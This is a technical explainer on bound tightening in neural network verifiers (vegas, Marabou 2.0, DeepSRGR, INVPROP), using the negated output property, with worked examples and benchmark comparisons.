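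The backward pass computes its bounds with LPs, so a further argument is needed to show that these bounds contain the values x* produces. The values at layer k and all later layers satisfy the affine equations because the network computed them, and they satisfy each relaxed activation because the relaxation contains the activation's graph between the current bounds. They also lie within the current ranges and satisfy the negated output property. They are therefore a feasible point of the LP, so they lie between its minimum and maximum. Wu and colleagues make this argument by induction from the output layer backwards, since the ranges in one LP come partly from the LPs for later layers.

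Therefore, if any element becomes empty, x* cannot exist and the algorithm can return HOLD. The same is true if an LP is infeasible.

In the first round, the last forward element, F_L, contains every output that the input region can produce. In later rounds, the forward pass also uses backward elements, which may exclude harmless inputs, so F_L need only contain the outputs of counterexamples. Wu and colleagues state the stronger property without limiting it to the first round, but their theorem needs only the weaker one, which they state correctly when they define the elements.

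Wu and colleagues also prove that the backward pass is monotone, meaning that the new Bₖ is always contained in the old one. They derive this from the definitions of the conditional transformer and the meet, but their definition of the meet requires only that it keep every point the two elements share. Monotonicity requires that it add no points from outside them. Boxes satisfy both conditions, since the intersection of two ranges is again a range. In DeepPoly, if two elements have different lower lines for the same neuron, a single element cannot hold both, so an implementation has to choose one. It can still intersect the neuron's ranges exactly, so the ranges never widen. A missing or badly chosen line reduces precision but does not affect soundness.

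### How many linear programs a round takes

With q neurons in the network, a backward pass solves up to 2q LPs. Wu and colleagues give the complexity as O(q · LP(p, q)), where LP(p, q) is the work needed to solve one LP with q variables and p constraints. The median network has 5,845 activations in the one of their two benchmark groups with smaller networks. Each activation has a pre-activation and a post-activation value, so a full pass solves more than 23,000 LPs.

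The formula uses the size of the whole network for every LP, but the LPs near the output contain only a few layers and are much smaller than those near the input. The first half of a backward pass therefore takes less computation than the second.

The LPs for neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so vegas can solve them in parallel. The build instructions in GitHub's *vegas* repository compile the verifier from a branch of Marabou, and one option sets how many neurons of a layer it processes at the same time. Different layers must be processed in order, because each layer's LPs use the narrowed ranges of the layers after it. A network of 140 layers would therefore still need many sequential steps, even with unlimited processors.

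A verifier can avoid LPs altogether by running interval arithmetic in reverse, as *BernBRS* (2026) does for networks with Bernstein polynomial activations. It combines the forward bounds on a layer's inputs with the backward bounds on its outputs to get tighter bounds on the inputs. This is the rule from the previous section that isolates one term and bounds the rest, and it also gives up precision for speed.

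### When the loop stops

The pseudocode does not specify when to stop. For piecewise-linear activations such as the Leaky ReLU, vegas stops after a round that fixes no new phase, which usually happens within six rounds. The loop must end because every round except the last fixes at least one phase and the network has finitely many activations. The repository also has a mode that runs a single backward pass, followed by one more forward pass.

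The bounds may still be improving when the stopping rule ends the loop. Wu and colleagues say that their framework has no guaranteed fixed point, a state in which another round would change nothing. On the earlier query y ≥ 2.5, a verifier that bounded z₁ and z₂ with only the triangle relaxation would fix no phase in the first round and stop. Two more rounds would have reduced DeepPoly's upper bound on y from 3 to 2.67 and then to 2.22, which proves the property. The exact ReLU rule avoids this problem.

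The rule still makes sense as a way to spend time. Fixing a neuron's phase removes its relaxation entirely, along with a possible case split. Slightly shrinking a triangle may not change the final answer, so it is hard to justify solving thousands of LPs per round for that.

### The exact search at the end

If the loop stops without a proof, vegas encodes the remaining problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables may take only whole-number values. For an unstable ReLU with bounds l and u, a standard encoding uses one variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

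a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 the constraints force a = z, and with δ = 0 they force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. So δ represents the phase, and the solver searches over case splits by searching over δ. Leaky ReLUs have a similar encoding. The MILP also contains the input region, the affine layers, the negated output property and the linear constraints from the final abstract elements. Wu and colleagues solve it with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

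Even when the forward-backward analysis fails to prove the property, it helps this search. A ReLU with a known phase needs no δ. For the others, tighter bounds l and u shrink the region that MILP solvers have to consider when they let δ take fractional values to rule out branches early.

Output-conditioned bounds preserve both SAT and UNSAT answers in the exact encoding. Every counterexample satisfies the bounds, so adding them cannot turn a SAT query into an UNSAT one. Any solution to the MILP is a real counterexample, because the MILP encodes the network exactly rather than relaxing it. The verification is therefore complete for piecewise-linear networks, given enough time. Without the exact search, the algorithm would have to return UNKNOWN whenever the loop ended without a proof, and vegas also has an option for that mode.

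### Networks with skip connections

The description so far assumes a chain, in which each layer feeds only the next one. Decima's layers don't form a chain. A GNN computes the embedding eᵢ of node i by

eᵢ = g(Σⱼ f(eⱼ)) + xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the neighbours of node i, f and g are small feed-forward networks, and xᵢ is the node's own input. The addition of xᵢ bypasses f and g. Such a bypass is called a residual or skip connection, and it means that one layer can feed several others at different depths.

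The backward pass must process each layer only after all the layers that use its output. Wu and colleagues draw a graph with one node per layer and an arrow from each layer to every layer it feeds. They process this graph in post-order, which visits a node after everything reachable from it. If layer A feeds B and D, B feeds C, and C feeds D, the order is D, C, B, A. On a plain chain, the order runs from L down to 2. A wrong order would still give valid bounds, because the old ranges of the later layers remain valid, but the LPs would not use the improvements from the current pass.

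### Properties that can fail in several ways

The algorithm needs the property's violation to be a conjunction of linear constraints, meaning constraints that all hold together, because the LPs can use these directly. Many properties can fail in several alternative ways, so their negation is a disjunction, which an LP cannot express.

Wu and colleagues face this problem when checking strategy-proofness, which requires that users cannot get a job scheduled sooner by misstating how much work it involves. Decima gives a score pᵢ to each stage of work that it could schedule next and picks the stage with the highest score. A user gains if any of their stages i scores above every stage j of the other jobs. For a fixed i, the violation is the conjunction of pᵢ > pⱼ over all those j, which one run can handle. But the user may have several candidate stages, and the property is violated if any of them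 outscores all the other jobs' stages.

The direct solution runs the analysis once for each candidate stage. The property holds if every run returns HOLD and fails if any run finds a counterexample. With many candidates, this repeats almost the same analysis many times.

Wu and colleagues reduce the repetition by verifying a group of stages in one run. Stage i's score is pᵢ = h(eᵢ, z), where eᵢ is the stage's embedding, z is a summary of the whole graph, and h and z are the same for every stage. They introduce an artificial embedding e′ that can take any value in a region I, chosen to contain every eᵢ in the group. If h(e′, z) satisfies the requirement for every e′ in I, then each real score does too, because each eᵢ lies in I.

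They illustrate this with three one-dimensional embeddings in [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5]. The artificial embedding ranges over [−2, 5]. If the run on it fails, the result is inconclusive for the three real stages, since the offending value of e′ may belong to none of them. The algorithm then removes the stage whose removal shrinks the region most, here the third, and checks that stage on its own. If that check returns HOLD, it tries the remaining two together, with e′ in [−2, 3]. It continues until it has proved the property for every stage or an individual check does not return HOLD.

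The region I also drops any connection between e′ and the rest of the graph, so the shared run can fail even when every individual run would succeed. In the worst case, n stages take n failed shared runs and n individual runs, twice as many as the direct method. The saving depends on the first few shared runs succeeding.

The method also requires all the outputs in question to come from the same function. The digit classifier from the first section doesn't meet that condition because each digit's score has its own weights in the last layer, so its nine ways of failing still need nine separate analyses.

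## How does Marabou 2.0 run backward and forward-backward analysis?

The vegas tool ran the forward-backward analysis once, before Gurobi did an exact search. Marabou 2.0 has its own search and includes the same analysis as one of several ways to tighten bounds.

### The Network-level Reasoner

Marabou receives a query as a flat collection of variables, equations, bounds and activation constraints. Layer-by-layer analysis needs the network's layers, so a component called the Network-level Reasoner rebuilds them as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a layer with its weights, the layers that feed it and the variables that stand for its neurons. Marabou infers this graph from the constraints, including skip connections, so it can analyse networks that a user has written out by hand, such as Decima. If the inference fails, Marabou does not start the Reasoner and cannot run any of the layer-by-layer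 analyses.

In their description of Marabou 2.0, Wu and colleagues list seven such analyses:

1. interval arithmetic
2. symbolic bound propagation, which carries linear expressions from layer to layer where interval arithmetic carries only ranges
3. DeepPoly/CROWN
4. LP-based bound tightening
5. forward-backward analysis, which they take from the Decima paper
6. MILP-based bound tightening
7. iterative propagation

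DeepPoly/CROWN is the default. Analyses 4 to 7 need an external LP solver, so Marabou cannot run the forward-backward analysis without one.

At each new state of the search, the Reasoner starts from the latest bounds on all variables, including those that a case split has just changed, and passes any tighter bounds straight back to the search. Marabou records the search level at which it derived each bound and phase. When it backtracks past a split, it restores the earlier bounds and phases, which removes any bounds that depended on that split.

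DeepPoly/CROWN is a forward-only method that does not use the output property itself, but this exchange can make its bounds depend on that property. Inside Marabou, it starts from whatever bounds the search holds, so if some of those came from the negated output property, the new bounds depend on it too. One backward pass at the start can therefore improve every later DeepPoly run in the search without solving any more LPs.

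### How a user selects the analysis

According to its README, Marabou can tighten bounds with LP relaxation, but this requires Gurobi and a build with the ENABLE_GUROBI flag switched on. The README does not name a setting for the forward-backward analysis.

Marabou's Python documentation doesn't list an option for backward analysis. Its thirteen options cover parallel search, time limits, splitting, the amount of printed output and a mode that hands the query to a MILP solver. The copyright notice ends in 2019, and Isac calls the documentation outdated. The instructions for vegas, which is built from a branch of Marabou, do include the choice between a single backward pass and repeated rounds.

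Marabou's MILP mode works similarly to vegas. Marabou preprocesses the query, runs its bound analyses, then encodes the remaining problem as a MILP for Gurobi to solve. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries.

### The output property as a bound or as a constraint

Marabou treats a bound on a single variable differently from a linear constraint over several variables. Isac's example query expresses the violation y = −1 by setting both the lower and upper bounds of the output y to −1. A violation such as y₁ ≥ y₂ involves two variables, so it needs a linear constraint. The Python interface also accepts linear constraints, and Wu and colleagues show one that requires the first output to be at most half the second.

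The form of the property affects how much a backward pass can derive. In the previous section, assuming y₁ ≥ y₂ shrank the forward ranges of y₁ and y₂ from [0, 4] and [3, 6] to [3, 4] each. An LP with only the tightened ranges still allows y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 4, which is not a violation, but adding the constraint y₁ ≥ y₂ excludes that point.

A user can express the constraint y₁ ≥ y₂ as a bound, without weakening it, by adding a neuron d = y₁ − y₂ to the network and requiring d ≥ 0. The new neuron is affine, so it adds no relaxation error. Shmuel and Katz assume that every query has a single output and that a positive output means a violation, and they note that common queries are easy to rewrite in this form.

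A violation made of two constraints, d₁ ≥ 0 and d₂ ≥ 0, takes slightly more work, because the single output has to be the smaller of the two. One extra ReLU can compute it:

d = d₁ − r,  r = max(0, d₁ − d₂).

An LP with the triangle relaxation loses no precision from this, because d ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0 imply d₁ ≥ 0, and d ≥ 0 and r ≥ d₁ − d₂ imply d₂ ≥ 0. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower bounds on r when the ReLU is unstable, so it loses one of these two constraints.

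Some properties connect the output to the input. Wu and colleagues describe a robot navigation study that used Marabou to look for infinite loops. The query chains several copies of the controller, one for each time step, and requires the last state to equal the first. The later-layers LPs for hidden neurons leave out the input layer, so instead of that equation they can use only the weaker constraint that the last state must lie within the range allowed for the first.

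### What the preprocessor derives without an LP

Marabou passes some information from the output to the hidden neurons whichever analysis the user selects. Before the search, its preprocessor repeatedly propagates bounds over all the constraints in the query, including the negated output property. If the new bounds fix a ReLU's phase, the ReLU becomes a linear constraint and no longer needs to be split on. The preprocessor then merges variables that have become equal, such as the values before and after an active ReLU, and removes those that have become constant. Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made bound propagation about 60 times faster than in the first version of Marabou, where it could take much of the running time.

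Each step of the propagation uses a single constraint and the current bounds of its variables. On small networks that can be enough. Take the query y ≥ 2.5 on the two-neuron network, where y = a₁ + a₂ and the inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Done by hand, the propagation runs as follows:

- As in the earlier worked example, it first finds that both ReLUs are active, with z₁ and z₂ at least 0.5.
- The equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ then narrow x₁ to [0, 1] and x₂ to [−0.5, 0.5], which lowers the upper bounds of z₁ and z₂ to 1.5.
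- With a₂ ≤ 1.5, the output constraint gives a₁ ≥ 1, and by symmetry a₂ ≥ 1. The input equations now leave only x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.
- At that input y = 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

The propagation needed no LP or split. It also settles the query from the previous section that the forward-backward algorithm failed to settle when it treated each neuron's range separately. For that query, the LPs found z₁ ≤ 0.25 and z₂ ≥ 2.5, where z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 2. The backward pass did not reach the input, but the preprocessor's constraints include both equations, so the preprocessor derives x ≤ 0.25 and x ≥ 0.5 and reports UNSAT.

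An LP still has the advantage when a bound follows only from several constraints together, because it looks for the best combination of them for each neuron it bounds. Marabou's simplex engine can find some of these combinations as it rearranges its equations, but which ones it finds depends on the rearrangements made during the search.

Marabou's forward-backward analysis therefore only improves on the preprocessor's bounds, so its gain is smaller than a comparison with a purely forward method would suggest.

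### The final tightening step of Shmuel and Katz

Shmuel and Katz use a modified forward-backward analysis differently, in an extension of Marabou that adds linear inequalities over two or three ReLUs at once, called multi-neuron bounds. The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it ignores that several neurons depend on the same inputs. An inequality over several neurons can capture some of that dependence, but computing one for every group of neurons takes too long. Shmuel and Katz therefore choose a few neurons that look likely to help, using scores borrowed from the rules that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split.

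One round of their procedure has four steps:

1. DeepPoly computes bounds and linear relaxations for the whole network. If the bounds contradict each other or the output property, the query is UNSAT.
2. A scoring rule picks two or three unstable neurons from one layer.
3. The procedure builds multi-neuron bounds for them. It tightens these by splitting the chosen neurons into their phases, bounding each combination separately and keeping the loosest result, which is valid for all of them.
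4. The final tightening step solves LPs with all the constraints so far and updates the bounds on every neuron.

The rounds repeat until the last step changes nothing or they reach a limit, which Shmuel and Katz set at ten. Tightening bounds counts as progress here even if no new phase is fixed, whereas vegas ended its loop after such a round.

The multi-neuron bounds have the form

ε₁(a₁ − s₁z₁) + ε₂(a₂ − s₂z₂) ≤ d,

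where each ε is −1, 0 or 1, each s is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line, and d is the constant that the procedure tries to make small. Leaving out the choices with fewer than two nonzero ε, there are 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

The two-neuron network shows what such a bound adds to a backward pass. Both upper lines have slope ½, so with both signs positive the inequality is (a₁ − ½z₁) + (a₂ − ½z₂) ≤ d. The triangles alone allow each bracket to reach 1, which gives d = 2. But for a real ReLU, a − ½z equals ½|z|, so the left side is ½|x₁ + x₂| + ½|x₁ − x₂|. This equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which is at most 1 in the input region, so d = 1 is valid.

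With the new bound, the later-layers LP for z₁ under the assumption y ≥ 2.5 has no solution, so the query is UNSAT. Since a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5, the bound requires z₁ + z₂ ≥ 3, but combined with a₁ ≥ z₁ and a₂ ≥ z₂ it also requires z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. With the triangles alone, this LP gave only z₁ ≥ −1. The LP still omits the input equations, but the constant d includes part of their effect because computing it took the input region into account.

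The final tightening step alternates between forward and backward passes, both of which use LPs. A neuron's LP contains every constraint on its own layer and on the layers before it in the forward pass, or after it in the backward pass. Both passes take their constraints from the input region, the unsafe output set, the current bounds, the linear relaxations and the multi-neuron bounds. The output constraints apply only to the last layer, so in the forward pass they affect a hidden neuron only through bounds that an earlier backward pass has tightened.

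Marabou 2.0's forward-backward analysis uses Gurobi to solve LPs in both passes. The Decima algorithm solves them only in its backward pass, since its forward pass is a DeepPoly analysis. A round in Marabou 2.0 therefore takes about twice as many LPs if each pass looks for a minimum and a maximum of every neuron.

Shmuel and Katz illustrate the procedure on a small network whose output should never be negative. DeepPoly alone gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, which is too low to prove this. The procedure derives eight multi-neuron bounds from two neurons in the second hidden layer, and the final tightening raises the lower bound to 0.1.

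The whole procedure runs only once, before the search starts. Shmuel and Katz write that calling it again during the search "would incur an intolerable computational toll", so Marabou uses DeepPoly to tighten bounds after each split, starting from the improved bounds. In their tests, the extended Marabou settled 301 of 344 queries, against 202 for the version that used DeepPoly throughout, though that comparison measures the combined effect of the multi-neuron bounds and the final tightening.

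The number of LPs explains the decision. A full backward pass over the median network in the smaller Decima group requires solving more than 23,000 LPs, so running one at every state of a thousand-state search would require more than 23 million. Most of those states are deep in the search tree, where each one rules out only a small part of the problem.

### Using the bounds again for another query

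Many tasks require a series of related queries about one network. For instance, a program may verify several values of ε in turn to find the largest one for which a classifier is robust around an image. Bounds from one query could save time on the next if they are still valid.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) define when this is safe for a related kind of information, impossible combinations of ReLU phases. A query q₂ refines a query q₁ if both concern the same network and the input region and unsafe output set of q₂ lie inside those of q₁, respectively. They prove that if q₂ refines q₁, any combination of phases that is impossible under q₁ is also impossible under q₂.

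The same argument covers output-conditioned bounds. If q₂ refines q₁, every counterexample to q₂ is also a counterexample to q₁, so a bound that holds for all counterexamples to q₁ holds for those of q₂. Forward-only bounds need only the condition on the input region:

| Change from the earlier query to the new one | Forward-only bounds | Output-conditioned bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller region, same violation | valid | valid |
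| Same region, stricter violation | valid | valid |
| Same region, looser violation | valid | may be invalid |
| Same region, another wrong digit | valid | may be invalid |
| Larger region | may be invalid | may be invalid |

Bounds derived for one query may not hold for another. In the two-neuron network, the query y ≥ 2.5 led to z₁ ≥ 0.5. If the next query is y ≥ 1.5, the input (1, −1) is a counterexample with y = 2 and z₁ = 0, so a verifier that kept the old bound would exclude it. If the verifier also kept x₁ ≥ 1.25 from the last step of the first proof, it would wrongly answer UNSAT.

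Refinement is useful mainly after a query that returned SAT or timed out, because if q₁ is UNSAT, all its refinements are too and need no further work. For example, if a search for the robust radius finds a counterexample at ε = 0.08 and none at ε = 0.04, the next query, at 0.06, can reuse bounds from the 0.08 query because its region is smaller. It can't reuse bounds from the 0.04 query, because its region is larger than that one.

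Elsaleh and colleagues implemented their method for phase combinations in Marabou. When the verifier finds a branch infeasible, it records the splits that led there. A SAT solver, a program that solves logical formulas over true-or-false variables, checks later branches against the record and can reject a branch or deduce the phase of another ReLU. The researchers measured speedups of up to 1.9 times on three tasks: finding a robust radius, splitting the input region, and finding a smallest set of input features that determines the answer.

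Their definition would also cover a phase that a backward pass fixes before any split. If every counterexample has neuron 1 active, then the phase "neuron 1 inactive" is by itself an impossible combination, and it would remain impossible in any refinement of the query. The published algorithm records a combination only when a branch fails, so it would have to store such phases separately. The numerical bounds would also need separate storage, because the SAT solver handles only phases.

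Bounds from backward analysis are simplest to reuse when the verifier splits the input region. Each part has a smaller region and the same unsafe set, so the bounds from one analysis before the split are valid for every part. Marabou's split-and-conquer mode, which divides a query among several processors, splits the input ranges by default when the network has at most ten inputs.

### Output-conditioned bounds in proofs

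Marabou's proofs of UNSAT answers are trees that mirror the search. The nodes hold the lemmas that justify ReLU bounds. Each leaf holds a vector of multipliers for the network's equations, and the resulting weighted sum is an equation that the variable bounds cannot satisfy. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 benchmarks. These proofs had over 1.46 million leaves. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of them, and a trusted external solver confirmed the rest.

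Such a proof can use the output property because its negation is part of the query, so a checker can rely on it just as it can on the input region. In the worked example, deriving a₁ ≥ 0.5 from y ≥ 2.5 and a₂ ≤ 2 is an ordinary proof step that uses one equation. The proof is valid only for that query and its refinements, which is all an UNSAT answer covers.

The LPs are harder to cover in a proof. Along with each bound, an LP solver can return multipliers that show why no better value exists, and these could serve as evidence. But the multipliers apply to the triangle's upper line as well as to the network's equations, and that line is not part of the query. It depends on the neuron's bounds at the time, which may come from an earlier LP, and the proof must then include that LP's multipliers too. Marabou's lemmas justify bounds on single variables, and the upper line relates two, so the proof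 format would need a new kind of step.

Wu and colleagues state that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features and does not yet cover the parallel mode. Isac's tutorial from July 2026 still lists proofs as unavailable in split-and-conquer mode. A user who wants a checkable UNSAT answer may therefore have to give up faster methods.

This matters more for backward analysis than for most techniques, because only a real counterexample can expose a wrong output-conditioned bound, whereas any test input can expose a wrong forward-only bound. The external solver can also introduce errors, as Marabou's fault in the 2024 competition showed.

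## How do other verifiers tighten hidden bounds with the output property?

The backward passes in vegas and Marabou solve two LPs for every neuron, which limits how often a verifier can run them. Other tools also assume that the property fails, but compute the consequences differently. One uses fewer LPs, another replaces the LP solver with gradient ascent on a GPU, and others work with exact input regions or plain intervals.

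### Spurious-region-guided refinement

Yang and colleagues built DeepSRGR in 2020, before vegas. It first runs DeepPoly. For each wrong label t that DeepPoly can't exclude, it collects the linear constraints on the network and adds the violation y_c − y_t ≤ 0, where c is the correct label. Yang and colleagues call the resulting set a spurious region, because it contains no real counterexample if the property holds.

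In each round, DeepSRGR solves LPs for the smallest and largest value of every input and every unstable neuron. It then reruns DeepPoly with the narrower ranges and any newly fixed phases. It stops when the region becomes empty or after five rounds. Its LPs cover the whole network, so they account for neurons that share inputs, which the later-layers LPs in vegas do not.

Once DeepSRGR has excluded a label t, it adds the constraint y_c ≥ y_t to the LPs for the remaining labels. It therefore starts with the label that DeepPoly came closest to excluding.

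A verifier can also replace y_c − y_t ≤ 0 with y_c = y_t. Because the network is continuous and the input region is convex, the line from the original image to any misclassified one contains a point where the correct label ties with another for the highest score. If there is no such tie, there is no counterexample. The resulting hidden-neuron bounds may not hold for counterexamples where the wrong label scores strictly higher, but an UNSAT answer is still valid.

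Yang and colleagues measured the largest ε that each tool could verify for three images of digits on each of seven networks. DeepSRGR's was 10% to 38% larger than DeepPoly's, with the largest gains on the smallest network. At this larger ε, DeepSRGR fixed, on average, 10% to 74% of the ReLUs that DeepPoly had left unstable.

In a harder test with 50 images on each of four networks, DeepPoly verified 72 of the 200 queries and DeepSRGR verified 127. The average time per query ranged from 13 minutes on the smallest network to two and a half hours on the largest, and one query took 17 hours.

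More rounds helped little. Yang and colleagues reran 15 failed queries on the smallest of these four networks. DeepSRGR proved two of them with a limit of 20 rounds and no others with a limit of 50. In the regions that it still could not exclude, no phase changed after the ninth round. This supports the stopping rule in vegas, which ends the loop after a round that fixes no new phase.

The narrowed input ranges also limit how much of the input region can be misclassified as t, because every counterexample with label t lies inside the box that the LPs compute for t. Yang and colleagues used the box's volume to bound the misclassified share on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In more than 75% of the runs, their bound was less than a tenth of the one from DeepPoly alone. The tie constraint doesn't work here, because a box around the ties may leave out most of the counterexamples.

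### INVPROP: a multiplier for the output constraint

LP solving took up much of DeepSRGR's running time. Kotha and colleagues designed INVPROP to use the same information without an LP solver. It relies on the dual of the LP, a second optimisation problem with one multiplier for each constraint of the original. When the original LP is a minimisation, any permitted multipliers give a valid lower bound on its minimum, and the best ones give the minimum itself. INVPROP improves the multipliers by gradient ascent, which runs well on GPUs.

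The new ingredient is the multiplier for the output constraint, γ. Write the violation as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, with one row for each linear constraint, and let γ have one nonnegative entry per row. Every counterexample then satisfies

z(x) ≥ z(x) + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d),

because the added term is zero or negative. The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole input region is therefore a lower bound on z for all counterexamples. This minimisation has no output constraint, so a forward method such as CROWN can handle it.

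Kotha and colleagues also interpret the right-hand side as the output of a modified network, in which a skip connection adds z to a weighted copy of the original output. An existing verifier can bound this network without changes to its bounding method.

Robustness is violated when f(x) ≤ 0. The paper's background section gives the constraint for a violation as f(x) ≥ 0, which would select the inputs that satisfy the property.

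The query y ≥ 2.5 on the two-neuron network shows how γ works. The violation is 2.5 − y ≤ 0, so a lower bound on z₁ comes from minimising

z₁ + γ(2.5 − a₁ − a₂).

Both post-activation values have negative coefficients, so we replace them with their upper lines, ½z₁ + 1 and ½z₂ + 1. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this leaves

x₁ + x₂ + γ(0.5 − x₁).

Over the input box, the minimum is −2 at γ = 0, −1.25 at γ = 0.5, −0.5 at γ = 1 and −1 at γ = 2. All four are valid lower bounds on z₁ for counterexamples. At γ = 0 the output property has no effect, so the result is the forward-only bound. The best value, −0.5 at γ = 1, equals the whole-network LP bound.

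### The recursion

For deeper networks, INVPROP computes the bound with a recursion from the output to the input. It first merges H and d into the last layer, so that z_L = Hf(x) + d. Let c be 1 for the neuron whose lower bound we want and 0 for all others. The recursion starts with ν_L = −γ and then computes, for each earlier layer k,

ν̂ₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀνₖ₊₁.

The number −ν̂ is the coefficient of a neuron's post-activation value in the expression to be minimised. The next step depends on the neuron's phase:

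- active: ν = ν̂ − c
- inactive: ν = −c
- unstable: ν = u/(u − l) · max(ν̂, 0) + α · min(ν̂, 0) − c

If ν̂ is positive, the post-activation value has a negative coefficient, so the minimum uses the triangle's upper line, with slope u/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, the minimum uses a lower line a ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. At the input layer, the bound is

min over the input box of −(W₁ᵀν₁)ᵀx, minus Σ νₖᵀbₖ, plus Σ ul/(u − l) · max(ν̂, 0),

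where the last sum covers the unstable neurons. For an upper bound, INVPROP sets c to −1 and reverses the sign of the result.

In the example, the merged last layer is 2.5 − a₁ − a₂, so ν₂ = −γ and ν̂ = γ for both hidden neurons. With slope ½, ν is ½γ − 1 for the first neuron and ½γ for the second. The inputs then have coefficients 1 − γ and 1, and the constants add up to 2.5γ − 2γ = 0.5γ, which gives the same expression as above.

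The slopes α matter even without an output constraint. For the earlier network with output y = 2a₁ − x = |x|, DeepPoly, with a slope of 0 or 1, could prove only y ≥ −1. With α = ½, the lower line gives 2a₁ ≥ x and therefore y ≥ 0, so a forward-only method can prove the property y > −0.5. Optimising α in this way is called α-CROWN. It is older than INVPROP, which reduces to it when γ = 0. Comparing INVPROP with DeepPoly therefore measures the combined effect of better slopes and the output constraint.

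INVPROP keeps separate values of α and γ for the lower and upper bounds of each neuron. After each gradient step, it moves them back into their permitted ranges if necessary. Every permitted choice gives a valid bound, so INVPROP can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

### Repeated sweeps over the layers

In α-CROWN, a layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so one pass from input to output is enough. With γ, they depend on all layers, so INVPROP starts with forward bounds that are quick to compute. It then sweeps from the last hidden layer back to the input, updating each layer with the newest bounds on all the others, and repeats the sweep until the results stop improving.

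On the query y ≥ 2.5, the first sweep raises the lower bounds of z₁ and z₂ from −2 to −0.5, so both ReLUs remain unstable. However, the upper lines are now a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and the expression for z₁ becomes

x₁ + x₂ + γ(1.7 − 1.6x₁).

Since x₁ is at most 1, the bracket is at least 0.1 everywhere in the box, so the bound grows without limit as γ increases. At γ = 25 the bound is 2.5, which is above the neuron's upper bound of 2, so the query is UNSAT. The proof takes two sweeps and no case split. INVPROP's formula bounds only inputs and pre-activation values. The same dual applied to a₁ would have given a₁ ≥ 0.5 in the first sweep, and the exact ReLU rule would then have fixed the phase.

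Kotha and colleagues give a smaller example in which the layers on both sides of a neuron are needed. The network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1) for x in [−2, 2], and the goal is to find which x give an output between 1 and 1.02. The constraints before the first ReLU put its input in [−2, 2], and those after it only require that input to be at most 1.02. All the constraints together give [0, 0.01]. The triangle relaxation needs several sweeps to approach this range. The lower bound rises to −1.2 in the first sweep and to about −0.014 in the second.

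According to Kotha and colleagues, the computation needed to refine all the hidden bounds grows with the square of the network's depth, while the computation for ordinary forward verification grows linearly. They suggest using the output constraint only for layers close to the output, as they did on their largest network.

### Results on control problems

Kotha and colleagues report their largest gains on control problems, where the task is to enclose all states from which a system with a given controller would reach an obstacle. The input region is almost unrestricted, so forward-only bounds are nearly useless and most of the information comes from the output constraint.

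The first benchmark for INVPROP was a system with a two-dimensional state, analyzed as far as ten time steps back from the obstacle. Chaining the steps produced a 21-layer network. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds and gave an enclosure with 1.46 times the volume of the true set. ReBreach-LP, the best earlier tool available, took 42.9 seconds and gave an enclosure with 4,021 times the true volume, more than 2,500 times as large as INVPROP's.

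The second benchmark is a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state. ReBreach-LP gave a volume of 64 in 12 seconds, and 0.064 in 662 seconds when it split the output set into 15,625 parts. INVPROP gave a volume of 0.0000249 in 214 seconds. Kotha and colleagues call this 257 times tighter than the better ReBreach-LP result, but the printed volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of the figures probably has a misplaced decimal point.

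They also enclosed the set of inputs that a small classifier confidently treats as familiar. An exact MILP took 1,562 seconds and produced a convex shape with 1.47 times the true volume. INVPROP took 3.8 seconds and produced a shape with 4.39 times the true volume. After splitting the input region into four, INVPROP reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds. This is tighter than the MILP result because a union of four shapes can follow a non-convex set more closely than a single convex shape can.

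### Results on robustness

Robustness queries are a harder test of the output constraint, because their small input regions already give good forward bounds. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to the 2023 version of α,β-CROWN and ran it on the four digit classifiers from the DeepSRGR experiments, with 50 images each and a limit of five minutes per image. The counts of verified images, including those that Yang and colleagues reported for DeepPoly and DeepSRGR, are:

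| Hidden layers × neurons | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 14 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 × 100 | 19 | 31 | 38 | 39 |
| 6 × 200 | 14 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 36 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 127 | 149 | 154 |

Kotha and colleagues list 31 for DeepSRGR on the 6 × 200 network, but the original paper has 25. The row above it in their table also has 31, so this may be a copying error.

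Only the last two columns isolate the effect of the output constraint, which increased the number of verified images by five out of 200. Even without the constraint, α,β-CROWN beat DeepSRGR on every network. INVPROP also reduced the average time on three of the four networks, most on the 6 × 200 network, from 5.4 seconds to 1.0, but increased it on the 6 × 100 network from 6.7 seconds to 8.7. DeepSRGR's averages on these networks ranged from 781 to 8,960 seconds, though on different hardware.

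The largest test used an object detector with 167,000 neurons from the 2023 verification competition. A violation of its property is a conjunction of linear constraints, so a single run can use all of them. Of 464 queries, Kotha and colleagues set aside 348 that α,β-CROWN could verify in under four seconds without tightening any hidden bounds. Of the remaining 116, α,β-CROWN verified 48 within five minutes. With INVPROP on the last two hidden layers, it verified six more and was faster on almost all of the 48. More than half of the 116 still timed out.

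### Output constraints in α,β-CROWN since 2023

The auto_LiRPA library, which implements the CROWN family of methods, lists INVPROP among its supported algorithms. However, its *Bound Options* page describes a setting, on by default, that restricts optimisation to the last layer's bounds, and the page lists no option for output constraints.

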